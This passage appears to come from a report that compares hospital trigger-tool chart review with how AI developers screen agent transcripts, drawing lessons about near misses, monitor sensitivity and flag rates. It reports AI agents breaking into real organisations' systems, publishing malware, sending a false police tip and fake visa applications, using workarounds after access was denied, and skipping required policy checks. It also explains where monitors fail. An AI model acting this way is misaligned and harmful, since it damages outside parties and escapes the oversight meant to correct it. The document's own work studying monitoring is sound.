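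A larger Norwegian test gave a somewhat better result. In *Assessing Inter-rater Agreement Across Five Teams Applying the Global Trigger Tool* (Tvete, Deilkås and Neef, 2026), five teams reviewed the same 200 charts. For 57.5% of the charts, all five agreed on whether the patient had suffered any harm. The teams agreed more often about patients with long stays and many procedures, whose harm may have been easier to recognise.

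Simple percentages can overstate agreement between reviewers. In *Development of a trigger tool to identify harmful incidents, no harm incidents, and near misses in prehospital emergency care*, two nurses looked for triggers in 90 ambulance records. They gave the same answer in 95% of their 1,980 yes-or-no judgements, mostly because they agreed that a trigger was absent. At least one nurse saw a trigger in 162 of the judgements, and both saw it in only 59 of these (36%). Researchers therefore often report kappa, which discounts agreement by chance. It is 0 when reviewers agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.5 for the nurses and 0.48 for the five Norwegian teams.

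Griffin and Resar advise against using the tool to compare hospitals. They intended it for tracking one hospital over time, assuming that a team's habits stay fairly constant. *Test-Retest Reliability of an Experienced Global Trigger Tool Review Team* (2021) shows how that assumption can fail. At a Danish hospital, measured harm rose from 56 to 109 events per 1,000 patient-days while other safety measures held steady or improved. When the same experienced team reviewed new samples from both periods, it found more harm than it had the first time. The whole increase was in grade E, the mildest harm, which suggests that the team had become better at noticing minor events. Grade E made up 58% of all events in Classen and colleagues' study, so a change in how reviewers treat minor harm can shift the overall rate considerably.

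*An evaluation of the Global trigger tool method* (2025) found more consistency. Eight Norwegian teams re-examined 958 charts that had first been reviewed five to seven years earlier, and 84.9% of their new judgements on whether any harm had occurred matched the old ones. Agreement was lower on the number and severity of events. The share of admissions with any harm may therefore be a steadier measure than events per 1,000 patient-days, which Griffin and Resar recommend for tracking. But the share is the same whether a patient suffers one harm or three. A hospital could also mix some old charts into each new sample to check whether its reviewers' standards had changed.

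### What triggers and charts leave out

Many triggers are false alarms. Anti-nausea drugs, for example, are common after surgery, and most patients who receive them have not suffered an adverse event. Gutiérrez-Mendoza and colleagues found that the positive predictive value of individual triggers ranged from 0% to 100%, with an average of 54.5% for the Global Trigger Tool. Checking a trigger that rarely indicates harm uses up some of the 20 minutes reviewers have for each chart, so they may miss something else.

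Other harms have no trigger. In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, experts found 34 harmful drug events in a small group of patients, but only 10 had a link to a trigger. They found the other 24 by reading the charts. When the same experts repeated the work a year later, they found all 10 trigger-related events again but missed two of the others and found two new ones. In this small sample, triggers made the review more repeatable, but experts relying on triggers alone would have missed most of the events.

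Even a full reading of a chart depends on what staff wrote down. Classen and colleagues note that studies based on direct observation of care find more harm than chart reviews do. Reviewers also accept the notes at face value. In another training chart, staff suspected that one of three drugs had caused a 74-year-old woman's confusion but couldn't tell which, and the reviewers counted it as harm. If nobody had recorded that suspicion, the reviewers might have attributed her confusion to age or illness. A hospital that improves its notes may therefore appear to harm more patients.

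Missed diagnoses are especially hard to find this way, because a treatment that was never given leaves no antidote or repeat operation in the chart. The Global Trigger Tool also excludes most harm from care that staff failed to give. For example, reviewers count a stroke if a blood thinner caused the bleeding in the patient's brain, but not if it resulted from untreated high blood pressure.

Near misses go uncounted for two reasons. Many leave no trace in the chart, such as when a nurse notices a wrong pill and puts it back. Others leave a trace, but reviewers discard them. For example, a blood test may show that a patient's blood is dangerously slow to clot, which is a trigger, but if the patient does not bleed, reviewers don't record the case. Some of these cases would be errors that nobody caught but that caused no harm, such as an excessive dose of a blood thinner. Anyone adapting the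 method to measure near misses, in hospitals or in AI agents, should have reviewers record these cases separately. The ambulance tool is an attempt to do this in medicine.

### Automated triggers and wrong-side scans

Computers can search for many triggers without a reviewer, especially those based on drugs and laboratory results. Others are harder to automate. For example, the only sign of over-sedation may be a therapist's note that the patient was too tired to finish a session.

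Sheehan, Safdar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection and Remediation of Misidentification Errors in Radiology Examination Ordering*, built an automated trigger for a near miss that leaves a record. At a veterans' hospital in Wisconsin, clinicians ordering a scan chose "left", "right" or "none" from a menu and typed a short history, such as "left knee pain". The trigger flagged orders in which the menu choice and the history gave opposite sides. It also flagged orders for one-sided scans if they gave no side.

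The researchers ran the search on all 76,468 imaging orders from one year. It flagged 440, and three staff members who reviewed the patients' records confirmed 389 as errors, a positive predictive value of 88.4%. In 301 of these, the clinician had left out the side. The other 88 contained a contradiction, so most of the errors were less alarming than the term "wrong-side" suggests.

The hospital also had a safety checklist that staff completed before each scan. It recorded 154 wrong-side errors that year, but the trigger found only 47 of them.

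| Wrong-side errors recorded on the checklist | Number |
|---|---|
| Found by the trigger | 47 |
| Missed because of misspellings, unusual wording or cancelled orders | 18 |
| Missed because the order consistently named the wrong side | 89 |
| Total | 154 |

Better text matching might have caught the 18, but no search for contradictions could have found the 89. If a clinician selects "left" and types "left knee pain" for a patient whose right knee hurts, the order looks correct. Sheehan and colleagues suggest that retract-and-reorder could help find wrong-side errors too.

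The trigger found 342 errors that staff had not recorded as wrong-side errors on the checklist. In every case that the researchers reviewed, staff had still scanned the correct side, but for 116 of the 389 errors they had not corrected the order as the rules required. They usually corrected it when they only needed to change the menu choice, but followed the rules in just 5 of the 19 cases where the clinician had to place a new order. Staff probably worked out the correct side and did the scan without correcting the order. A search for corrected orders would not have found these near misses.

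The automated trigger could check a whole year of orders by the same rule, while a team using the Global Trigger Tool reviews about 240 charts a year and may change its standards. But the rule covers only one kind of error, and people still had to confirm that the orders it flagged were errors.

Language models can search the written notes that simpler triggers cannot interpret. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* describes a system that cut the review of about 9,000 patients' charts from nine weeks to ten minutes. In a separate comparison, a model had a sensitivity of about 95% and a specificity of about 94%, but only about 15% of its flags were correct. Those figures imply that the harm occurred in roughly one hospital encounter in 90. Expert readers would still have to check the flags before anyone could use them to count harms.

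### When a screen gives a rate

*Reflections on the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) Global Trigger Tool* argues that the accuracy of the triggers matters less than the sampling and the structured review. That is reasonable for a hospital that only wants to know whether harm is falling, because reviewers who miss three events in ten every year can still detect a change.

A broad screen followed by expert reading can tell a hospital what share of its patients it harms only if the sample of charts is random and the hospital knows what the screen misses. Experts must therefore read some unflagged charts too, as a separate team did at one hospital for Classen and colleagues. About a third of patients had been harmed, so missed events were relatively easy to find.

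Measuring a trigger's sensitivity is much harder when errors are rare. Sheehan and colleagues did not calculate their trigger's sensitivity because they considered the necessary manual review infeasible. The checklist showed that at least 107 of the 76,028 unflagged orders contained an error. At that rate, a reviewer would have to check about 700 unflagged orders to find one error.

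## Scanning agent transcripts: large searches and standing monitors

AI developers now screen their agents' transcripts in two stages, much as hospitals screen charts with the Global Trigger Tool. A quick first pass picks out transcripts with a warning sign, and a more careful reader, often another language model, examines those. A company may do this once, to search old transcripts, or run a standing monitor that checks each new transcript soon after the agent finishes. The published results come from testing, training and developers' internal use, so they do not show how often agents go wrong for customers.

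### Anthropic's two searches

In July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic began checking its own tests for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. In the runs that went wrong, Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve secret information. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

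Within a day, the review found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Four of the runs targeted the same company, where Claude reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another incident, Claude published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. In the third, it scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. All three count as realised harm, yet the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

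The overall rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is a poor estimate of how readily Claude attacks real systems because it includes runs in which the connection was not open. If the connection was open in only 1,000 runs, the rate among those would be one in 167.

In a follow-up report in September, Anthropic said it had relied on an AI agent for the search, and that the agent had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Because the search never reached these transcripts, better judgement about individual transcripts would not have helped. A hospital would make the same mistake if it drew a random sample of charts from a list that left out one ward.

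Anthropic then searched much more widely.

| | First search | Second search |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which internet access was possible | About 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other sources |
| Screen | An AI agent searched for signs of real internet access | An automated scan looked for signs such as web addresses and public network addresses |
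| Review | Anthropic examined the cases with the company that built the tests | Claude read the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged (1.9%) |
| Yield | Three incidents | The same three and the fourth, with no others of similar or worse severity |

The 481 million transcripts came from Anthropic's security testers, many other tests, training runs and the logs of subagents (helpers started by another agent). None came from customer use. The search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but four cases are too few to show how many others it might miss.

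The second search also covered fewer kinds of incident than its size suggests. A web address is a sensible trigger for finding agents that got online, but it would miss an agent that deleted the wrong folder on its own machine. The first stage excluded about 472 million transcripts, and only a review of some of them could show what it missed. Anthropic was also looking for incidents as serious as a break-in. Later in September, it discovered that Claude had sent false information to government websites, which it considers much less severe. The wider search did not rule out such cases, even if its population included them.

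A smaller review recorded some less serious events. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors read transcripts from the company's recent internal tests of unreleased models. They found no case in which a model broke out of a properly sealed test environment to reach outside systems. They did find faults in how staff had set up the environments, and models had exploited these faults without compromising any outside system. These cases are at least as valuable for measuring near misses as the four break-ins, but Anthropic did not publish a count of them.

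### Replaying an incident

Once a developer has found an incident, it can do something hospitals cannot, which is to restart the model from a particular point in the transcript. Anthropic did this with its models, sometimes after changing the evidence they were given, to see whether they would act differently.

The model that had stopped when it realised its target was real continued the attack in most of the reruns. Anthropic concluded that the original outcome may have been lucky.

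The same technique could help with near misses. Suppose an agent is about to delete a customer's files, checks the folder name and stops. The transcript shows only that the check worked once. If the developer replays the moment 100 times and the agent stops in 95 of them, the check is fairly dependable, but if it stops in 20, the customer was lucky. A hospital cannot rerun a nurse's near miss this way. Replays are only an approximation, though, because a model may behave differently if it detects that the situation is artificial.

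### OpenAI's standing monitor

Anthropic's searches looked back over months of transcripts, while OpenAI continuously monitors the coding agents its own staff use. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that a language model reads each session, including the agent's tool calls and written reasoning, within 30 minutes of its end. The model looks for actions that seem to conflict with the user's intention or company rules. It assigns each suspicious case a category and a severity, and staff investigate the alerts.

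Over five months, the monitor scanned tens of millions of transcripts. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately provoking the agents. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

"Tens of millions" could mean about 10 million to 90 million, so there was one moderate alert for every 10,000 to 90,000 transcripts. The rate of genuine errors at this level could be lower, since the alerts include deliberate tests and false alarms, or higher, since they leave out errors the monitor missed. IT Brief UK gives no figures for any of these.

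The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and it found others that people might not have noticed. In the US Inspector General's first study of hospitals, staff had reported only 14% of the harm that reviewers found. OpenAI's result suggests that the monitor can catch what people notice, but it does not show that the monitor catches nearly everything. Staff tend to report conspicuous errors, which are probably also the easiest for a monitor to find. The result would also be much weaker evidence if employees had reported five interactions than if they had reported 500.

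IT Brief UK also describes a near miss in which an agent received an "Access is denied" message and tried several workarounds, some of which would have made its actions look less suspicious. It eventually switched to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that the wording of the agent's standing instructions had encouraged the workarounds. After the company changed the wording, similar cases became less frequent but did not disappear.

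Staff found a cause and removed it before anyone was hurt, which is the kind of improvement hospitals hope to get from near misses. A fair before-and-after comparison would require knowing how many times agents encountered a restriction in each period.

Less than 0.1% of the traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, but that could still mean up to 10,000 transcripts in every 10 million. Most of the uncovered traffic came from custom setups and agents running on local machines. If staff use those for unusual or risky work, errors could be more common there than in the monitored traffic.

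### Published flag rates and their denominators

Developers also publish monitoring results in the system cards that accompany new models. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates per completion (a single response from the model). The monitor flagged less than 0.01% of completions for getting around a restriction, and less than 0.0002%, or two in a million, each for clearly dishonest behaviour and unauthorised data transfers.

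A rate per completion looks much smaller than a rate per session. If each session had 50 completions, flags on 0.01% of completions could affect up to 0.5% of sessions. The share would be lower if some sessions had several flags, as may happen when an agent tries more than one way around a restriction.

Anthropic's September report instead gave rates per training episode, which is one attempt at a training task. Depending on the model being trained and the stage of training, a language model flagged 1.7% to 4.1% of episodes for mild "biased reasoning". In these episodes, the model being trained recognised a rule or other constraint, reasoned its way to a convenient conclusion and then acted against the constraint. The most common form in Claude Mythos 5, found in 42% of its flagged episodes, was reasoning that the tests would not check.

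| What the monitor flagged | Setting | Denominator | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting around restrictions (Mythos Preview) | Offline monitoring | Completions | Less than 0.01% |
| Clearly dishonest behaviour (Mythos Preview) | Offline monitoring | Completions | Less than 0.0002% |
| Mild biased reasoning (Mythos 5) | Training | Episodes | 1.7% to 3.4% |
| Treating reckless, dishonest or destructive acts as acceptable in a supposed simulation (Mythos 5) | Training | Episodes | About 0.025% |
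| Moderate alerts (OpenAI) | Internal coding | Transcripts | About 0.001% to 0.01% |

These rates cannot be used to rank the settings by danger, because the behaviours and units differ and training includes faulty tasks that push models towards bad choices. The 0.025% came mainly from tasks in which the model operated websites and applications, and a flaw left some of those tasks without the intended solution. Anthropic warns that even its own models are difficult to compare, because the mix of training tasks changed.

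The figures also measure how often the monitor raised a flag, not how often the model got around restrictions. If the monitor missed most cases, the true rate could be higher than the reported "less than 0.01%".

Tests that provoke errors produce much higher figures. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18% to 25% of cases when testers had written the opening of its response. These figures measure what the model does after a bad start, and we cannot tell from the monitoring rates how often such starts occur in ordinary work.

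Flag rates also depend on what normal work looks like, so a flag that is strong evidence of trouble in an accounting session is very weak evidence in a hacking exercise. Anthropic has classifiers that normally stop customers from using Claude for hacking. When it ran them on the transcripts of its first three incidents, each classifier flagged more than 40% of the model's turns in every transcript and would have ended the session. But Anthropic does not use these classifiers in its cybersecurity tests, because hacking is the assigned task and they would flag too much of it.

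### How long errors stayed hidden

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed four more kinds of behaviour. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

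One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. The model filled in the tip form and claimed to have seen someone matching the description near the scene. The page contained no description of a suspect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

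The State Department also received false forms. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that a model under test submitted one visa application in May and 19 more in August. The department processed none of them.

| Event | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth break-in | January | August | By 9 September |
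| Earliest of the first three break-ins | April | 24 July | 27 July |
| Visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | 8 October |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |

The visa applications show most clearly why delay matters. The first did no damage, and if Anthropic had noticed it in May or June, the company might have prevented the other 19.

The police objected to the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip. Anthropic found the tip after 72 days and told the police nine days later. After the disclosures, White House officials said that AI companies must report incidents immediately. Such a rule could have removed only the nine days between finding the tip and reporting it.

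The delay was partly because few monitors covered this kind of work. Anthropic says it had monitored its internal coding agents but had mostly reviewed tests afterwards, by running automated checks on a sample of transcripts. If a company reviews 5% of its transcripts, it has a 95% chance of missing an error that appears in only one of them, even with a perfect reviewer. Since July, Anthropic has extended its monitoring to most internal use of agents. It has also added to its cybersecurity tests a classifier that blocks suspected escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person.

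Delayed discovery also distorts trends. If errors take two to seven months to surface, the latest months will look safer than earlier ones because many of their errors are still undiscovered. A fair comparison would give each month the same time for discovery, for example by counting only errors found within 90 days of occurring.

The company's response will affect later counts as well. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. That should prevent further false forms by removing the opportunity, even if Claude is still as inclined to submit them.

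The police tip is hard to classify. The department's website marked it as spam, so it never reached homicide detectives, but officials did not explain why the filter flagged it. If the filter responded to something suspicious in the message, this was an intercepted error. If it happened to discard a message that looked like a genuine tip, this was a harmless uncaught error, and the next false tip might get through.

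### What a scan can miss

A scan is unlikely to find behaviour that nobody thought to define as a problem. Claude's instructions in the Philadelphia case prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic, quoted by ABC News. A monitor that only compared the agent's actions with these instructions might not have flagged the false tip. A monitor that asked a broader question, such as whether the agent had deceived anyone outside the company, could have caught it, but would have produced more false alarms.

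To find problems that triggers miss, people or models can read a random sample of transcripts without a list of triggers and describe anything that looks wrong. Their descriptions can then become new triggers. In hospitals, experts reading whole charts found harmful drug events that no trigger had flagged.

Some errors leave an incomplete record. An agent may run on a local machine that sends no logs to the monitor, or an outside testing company may hold the transcripts. In other cases the developer has the records but cannot link them. A customer's agent might look up a price in one API call and charge the wrong amount in another. Each call may look normal on its own, and the error may be visible only when someone reads them together, as with the agents on the German wiki.

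A model reviewer can also make the same mistake as the agent it is checking. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the first three break-ins, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But a separate monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would probably have missed one of the incidents, because it accepted the agent's mistaken reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is working to make this monitor more robust and has added another in the meantime.

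A second reviewer adds less when it tends to miss the same events as the first. In the Global Trigger Tool, a single reviewer finds about 75% of events. If a second reviewer were equally good and made unrelated mistakes, the two together would find about 94%. Two copies of one model may miss nearly the same events. A model from another developer, or a person, is more likely to catch events the first model missed.

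It may also help to give the reviewer a different view of the evidence. Anthropic showed individual results from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the events that led up to them. These copies were much more likely than the original agent to read the results as signs of a real system.

Reviewers that depend on an agent's written reasoning may become less effective as models change. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading that reasoning. If alerts decline after a company introduces a new model, the model may be making fewer errors or leaving less evidence of them.

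### Cost, consistency and privacy compared with chart review

Model reviewers can read far more than people can. Claude read 9.2 million transcripts in Anthropic's second search. One person would need about 1,500 years of full-time work to review that many at the Global Trigger Tool's limit of 20 minutes per chart. The transcripts would also be harder to review in 20 minutes than most charts, since the runs behind the four incidents each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work by the model.

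Machine review still costs money, so a cheap first stage is useful. If having a model read a transcript costs one cent, reading 9.2 million would cost $92,000 and reading all 481 million would cost $4.8 million. Most of the human work comes at the end, when people investigate the alerts. OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts in five months come to about seven a day, which a small team could investigate properly. If a more sensitive setting raised 100 times as many, the team would have to skim or ignore most of them.

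A monitor can apply the same written standard to every transcript without tiring. But developers replace their monitors as better models appear, and a new monitor may flag problems that the old one missed. The number of flags could then rise even if the agents had not changed, just as measured harm rose when the Danish hospital's reviewers became better at spotting minor events. Developers can check for this by running the new monitor on last year's transcripts. If it flags twice as many problems there as the old one did, the standard has changed.

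Human reviewers can still be inconsistent at the final stage. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid flags on faulty training tasks as false positives, which kept those tasks in use too long. If the same thing happens with transcripts, real errors go uncounted and the monitor's positive predictive value looks lower than it is. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. A company could also have a second person check a sample of the dismissed cases without knowing the first reviewer's decision.

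Judgements about why an error happened can change too. In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, partly because Claude had written that it believed the targets were simulated. By September, after analysing the same transcripts more closely, Anthropic had concluded that Claude's behaviour showed two forms of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements. The first search still had the same number of incidents, but sorting them by cause would now give a different result.

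Automated review has a privacy advantage because people don't need to read most of the material. Hospital reviewers open the charts of patients who may not have been harmed, while OpenAI's monitor reads whole conversations but shows staff only those that look suspicious. This reduces human access but doesn't eliminate the privacy risk, because the monitor still processes any confidential material in the session.

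Missed errors are harder to count when people see only the flagged conversations. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI cannot yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour its monitor misses in real traffic without more targeted tests. A developer could ask some users to let people read a random sample of their unflagged sessions. It could also plant known errors in artificial sessions and count how many the monitor finds, without exposing anyone's private work.

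## Controlled tests: skipped checks and planted faults

Records of real work often don't show what the agent should have done. A transcript may show that an agent cancelled a booking but not whether the customer was entitled to cancel it. Similarly, a company whose monitor raised 25 alerts does not know how many errors the monitor missed. Researchers can avoid both problems by setting the tasks themselves. Some look for runs in which an agent reached the right result but skipped a check it should have made. Others plant faults and count how many a monitor finds.

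### The right result without the check

Suppose an airline lets customers cancel within 24 hours of booking. A customer tells the airline's AI agent that she booked this morning, gives her reservation number and asks to cancel. The agent should look up the booking date, but it takes her word for it and cancels. If she was telling the truth, the final database is correct, and an ordinary test would count the run as a success.

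Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, use the title's term for such a case, because the same shortcut would have broken the airline's policy if she had booked last week. They search for near misses in three steps:

1. For each action that changes data, such as a cancellation, they run code that tests the action against the company's policy. A language model wrote this code from the policy document.
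2. When the code needs a fact, such as the booking date, they search the earlier part of the transcript for a look-up that returned it. Any look-up that supplies the fact will do, but the customer's own statement does not count.
3. If the agent never looked the fact up and the final database is still correct, the run contains a near miss.

They applied this method to six models on 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, a common test of customer-service agents in which another language model plays the customer. Each model attempted each task four times.

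| Model | Runs with a data-changing action | Near misses, as a share of those runs | Share of all runs that broke policy | Share of all runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT5-chat | 98 | 17.3% | 12.0% | 48.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 97 | 14.4% | 19.5% | 27.0% |
| Gemini-3-pro | 85 | 14.0% | 20.5% | 22.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 116 | 12.1% | 22.0% | 40.5% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 93 | 8.6% | 18.2% | 39.9% |
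| Qwen2.5-72b | 144 | 8.4% | 20.7% | 61.1% |

GPT5-chat broke policy least often but had the highest near-miss rate, so the two measures do not rank the models in the same way.

The near-miss rates are also hard to compare across models, because they are calculated over all runs, but only successful runs can count as near misses. Qwen2.5-72b failed most of its tasks, so fewer of its runs could count. Its rate in the table is almost identical to that of GPT-oss-120b, but as a share of successful runs, its rate was about 16%, compared with about 7% for GPT-oss-120b.

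To check the method, one of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand and found near misses in 7% of them. The search code the team chose, written by Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with every label. Code written by GPT5.1-Codex also found every near miss, but most of its flags were false, and it would have put the rate at 17% to 20%. Without the hand labels, the researchers could have reported more than twice the true rate. The labelled runs included only about 28 near misses, all by two of the six models, so the chosen code may still miss some by the others.

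Agents most often skipped a check when moving a customer to a new flight. The policy requires the new flight's status to be "available", and many agents never looked it up. The researchers added the tool for checking a flight's status because the original benchmark lacked one, so the rate of skipped checks depends partly on how they set up the test, as well as on the mix of tasks.

These near misses are errors that nobody caught and that did no harm. A search for corrections cannot find them because there was nothing to reverse. If the agent had cancelled the wrong booking and the customer had made the agent restore it, a search for corrections could have found the error, but a search for missing look-ups might not have. A company that wants to measure near misses needs both searches and should report the two rates separately.

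### Counting skipped steps in other ways

The share of skipped checks can look much higher when researchers count individual actions instead of whole runs. In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) measured the share of data-changing calls in successful runs that lacked a look-up the policy required. For example, a shop's agent must check that an order is still pending before cancelling it.

Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuide, a system that turns a company's policy into a flowchart. A second model tracks where the conversation is in the flowchart and gives the agent the next step. They compared an agent using PolicyGuide with one that had no such help and one using PolicyGuard, their earlier system, which checks a change only when the agent is about to make it.

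| | Airline calls lacking a look-up | Retail calls lacking a look-up |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without help | 25.4% | 47.6% |
| PolicyGuard | 32.5% | 47.3% (80 of 169) |
| PolicyGuide | 15.6% | 34.7% (59 of 170) |

The retail calls are weaker evidence of a difference between PolicyGuide and PolicyGuard than the same number of independent calls would be. They came from at most 40 tasks, which each system attempted four times, and an agent that skips a look-up once will often skip it again on the same task. If the calls were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed only about 2% of the time.

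In a third set of tasks, for a telephone company, the same audit found no missing look-ups for any of the three systems. Kang and colleagues warn against reading this as perfect behaviour, because much of the company's policy concerns what the agent must ask the customer and in what order, which a search for look-ups cannot test. Two of the researchers therefore wrote a separate list of required steps for these tasks. Without help, the agent succeeded in 79 of 160 runs but followed every required step in only 28 of them. With PolicyGuide, it succeeded in 142 runs and followed every step in 90.

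Agents seem to leave steps out more often than they take them in the wrong order. *MANTRA* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents follow procedures, recorded 10,895 failed checks. Missing tool calls accounted for 76% of them, and pure ordering errors were rare.

The most alarming figure comes from the broadest count, in *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026). The paper introduces AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check transcripts against them. Of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned a perfect outcome score, 48 (83%) broke at least one procedural rule.

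That figure is weak evidence about today's agents, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024. It is also a poor measure of danger, because in 449 of the 723 recorded breaches the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the instructions prohibited but which rarely affects the outcome. GPT-4.1 broke that rule 29 times and o4-mini never did. But o4-mini was the only one of the three models to change customers' accounts without verifying their identity, which it did seven times. A company that compared only the total number of breaches would probably choose o4-mini and overlook its most serious fault.

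### Is a skipped check always an error?

If the rules require a check, skipping it is an error by the definition used in hospitals, because the agent omitted a necessary step. But some omissions matter much less than others. Sharma and colleagues describe an agent that correctly worked out "$248 + $259 = $507" without the calculator its instructions told it to use, and they ask whether such a shortcut is a bug or a sensible way to save time.

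The booking date is different because the customer could be mistaken or lying. Rabinovich and colleagues describe a similar case at a clinic, where a patient says she has a Gold membership, which comes with a discount. Almost every model they tried calculated the price without checking her membership. Honest patients still pay the right amount, so the skipped check goes unnoticed until someone makes a false claim.

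A developer could test whether a skipped check matters by repeating the run with one fact changed. The customer would still say that she booked this morning, but the database would show that she booked last week. If the agent looks up the date this time and refuses to cancel, it may have had a reason to skip the check before. If it cancels again, only the customer's honesty prevented a wrongful cancellation in the original run.

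Kang and colleagues ran a related test in which simulated customers used false claims to request changes that the airline's policy prohibited. The unaided agent made the prohibited change in 20% of attempts, compared with 12.5% for PolicyGuard and 8.7% for PolicyGuide. PolicyGuard made fewer prohibited changes than the unaided agent, although it skipped more look-ups in ordinary airline tasks. The difference is only six changes, with 80 attempts per system, but it is still a reason not to treat the share of skipped look-ups as a direct measure of danger.

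A skipped check may lead to a wrong result without any sign of trouble. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), 78% of a cheap agent's failures on the τ²-bench airline tasks left the database in a wrong state without an error message. Researchers added simple code that inspected the database before each change and blocked prohibited changes. In a small test, this raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 61% to 72%.

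A company may also decide that some checks are not worth doing. A shop might take customers' word about why they are returning a shirt, for example. It should then remove the check from the agent's instructions so that the audit no longer counts skipping it as an error.

*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) separates these judgements by recording, for each run, whether the work gave the agents an opportunity to fail, whether an agent skipped a check, whether the agents broke a company-wide rule, whether something stopped the failure, and whether it reached the final decision. For example, several agents might each give a customer a credit within their own limits but together exceed the company's cap. An agent that didn't look up earlier credits made an error even if the total stayed under the cap. If the total exceeded the cap but a finance check stopped the last payment, that would be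 an intercepted error.

### Dangerous orders for imaginary patients

Hospitals have long used planted errors to test the software doctors use to order drugs. The Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that publishes hospital safety ratings, includes such a test in its annual survey. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* explains that hospitals enter orders for invented patients to find out whether their software warns of possible harm. According to *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety*, experts based these orders on real incidents in which patients were seriously harmed or died.

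The testers know which orders are dangerous, so they can measure sensitivity without searching thousands of real orders for errors the software missed.

*Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* reports that a commercial product that supplies drug warnings to hospital software scored 94% with all its features switched on. A hospital that has turned some warnings off could score lower. The test also measures only whether the software gives a warning, and doctors may ignore warnings that appear too often.

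The same paper cites a study by Leung and colleagues that found 43% fewer preventable drug injuries for every 5% rise in a hospital's score. If that pattern continued, a 20-point rise would prevent almost 90% of these injuries, which is hard to believe. But the direction of the link suggests that performance on invented orders is at least somewhat related to what happens to real patients.

### Planting faults in agents' work

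Planted faults can reveal that a monitor works well for one agent and hardly at all for another. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, planted faults in live runs of several small agents. The faults trapped the agent in a loop, changed its goal, made its tools fail repeatedly or corrupted the data it received. The monitor had learned what normal steps looked like from healthy runs and raised an alarm when a run became too unusual.

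Dubey scored the monitor using AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen faulty run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. A score of 1 means that the monitor always rates the faulty run higher, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

When Dubey calibrated the monitor on runs of Qwen 2.5 and applied it to Llama 3.1, it scored 0.527 and raised false alarms on 75% of the healthy runs. After recalibration on healthy runs of Llama 3.1, it scored 0.885 on the same tasks with the same kinds of planted fault. A company that replaced the model behind its agent without recalibrating the monitor could therefore lose almost all of its ability to detect faults.

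This monitor relied on statistical patterns such as the wording of each step and the time it took. A monitor that uses a language model to read transcripts may cope better with a new agent, but its accuracy also needs measuring. Dubey had planned a cheaper system that would call such a model only for suspicious runs, assuming the model would catch 90% of faults and raise false alarms on 2% of healthy cases. In a test, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 55% of faults (95% confidence interval 44% to 65%) and raised false alarms on 5% of healthy cases. Dubey had expected the system to keep 82% of the detections the model would make by checking every step, but with the measured figures it kept only 43%.

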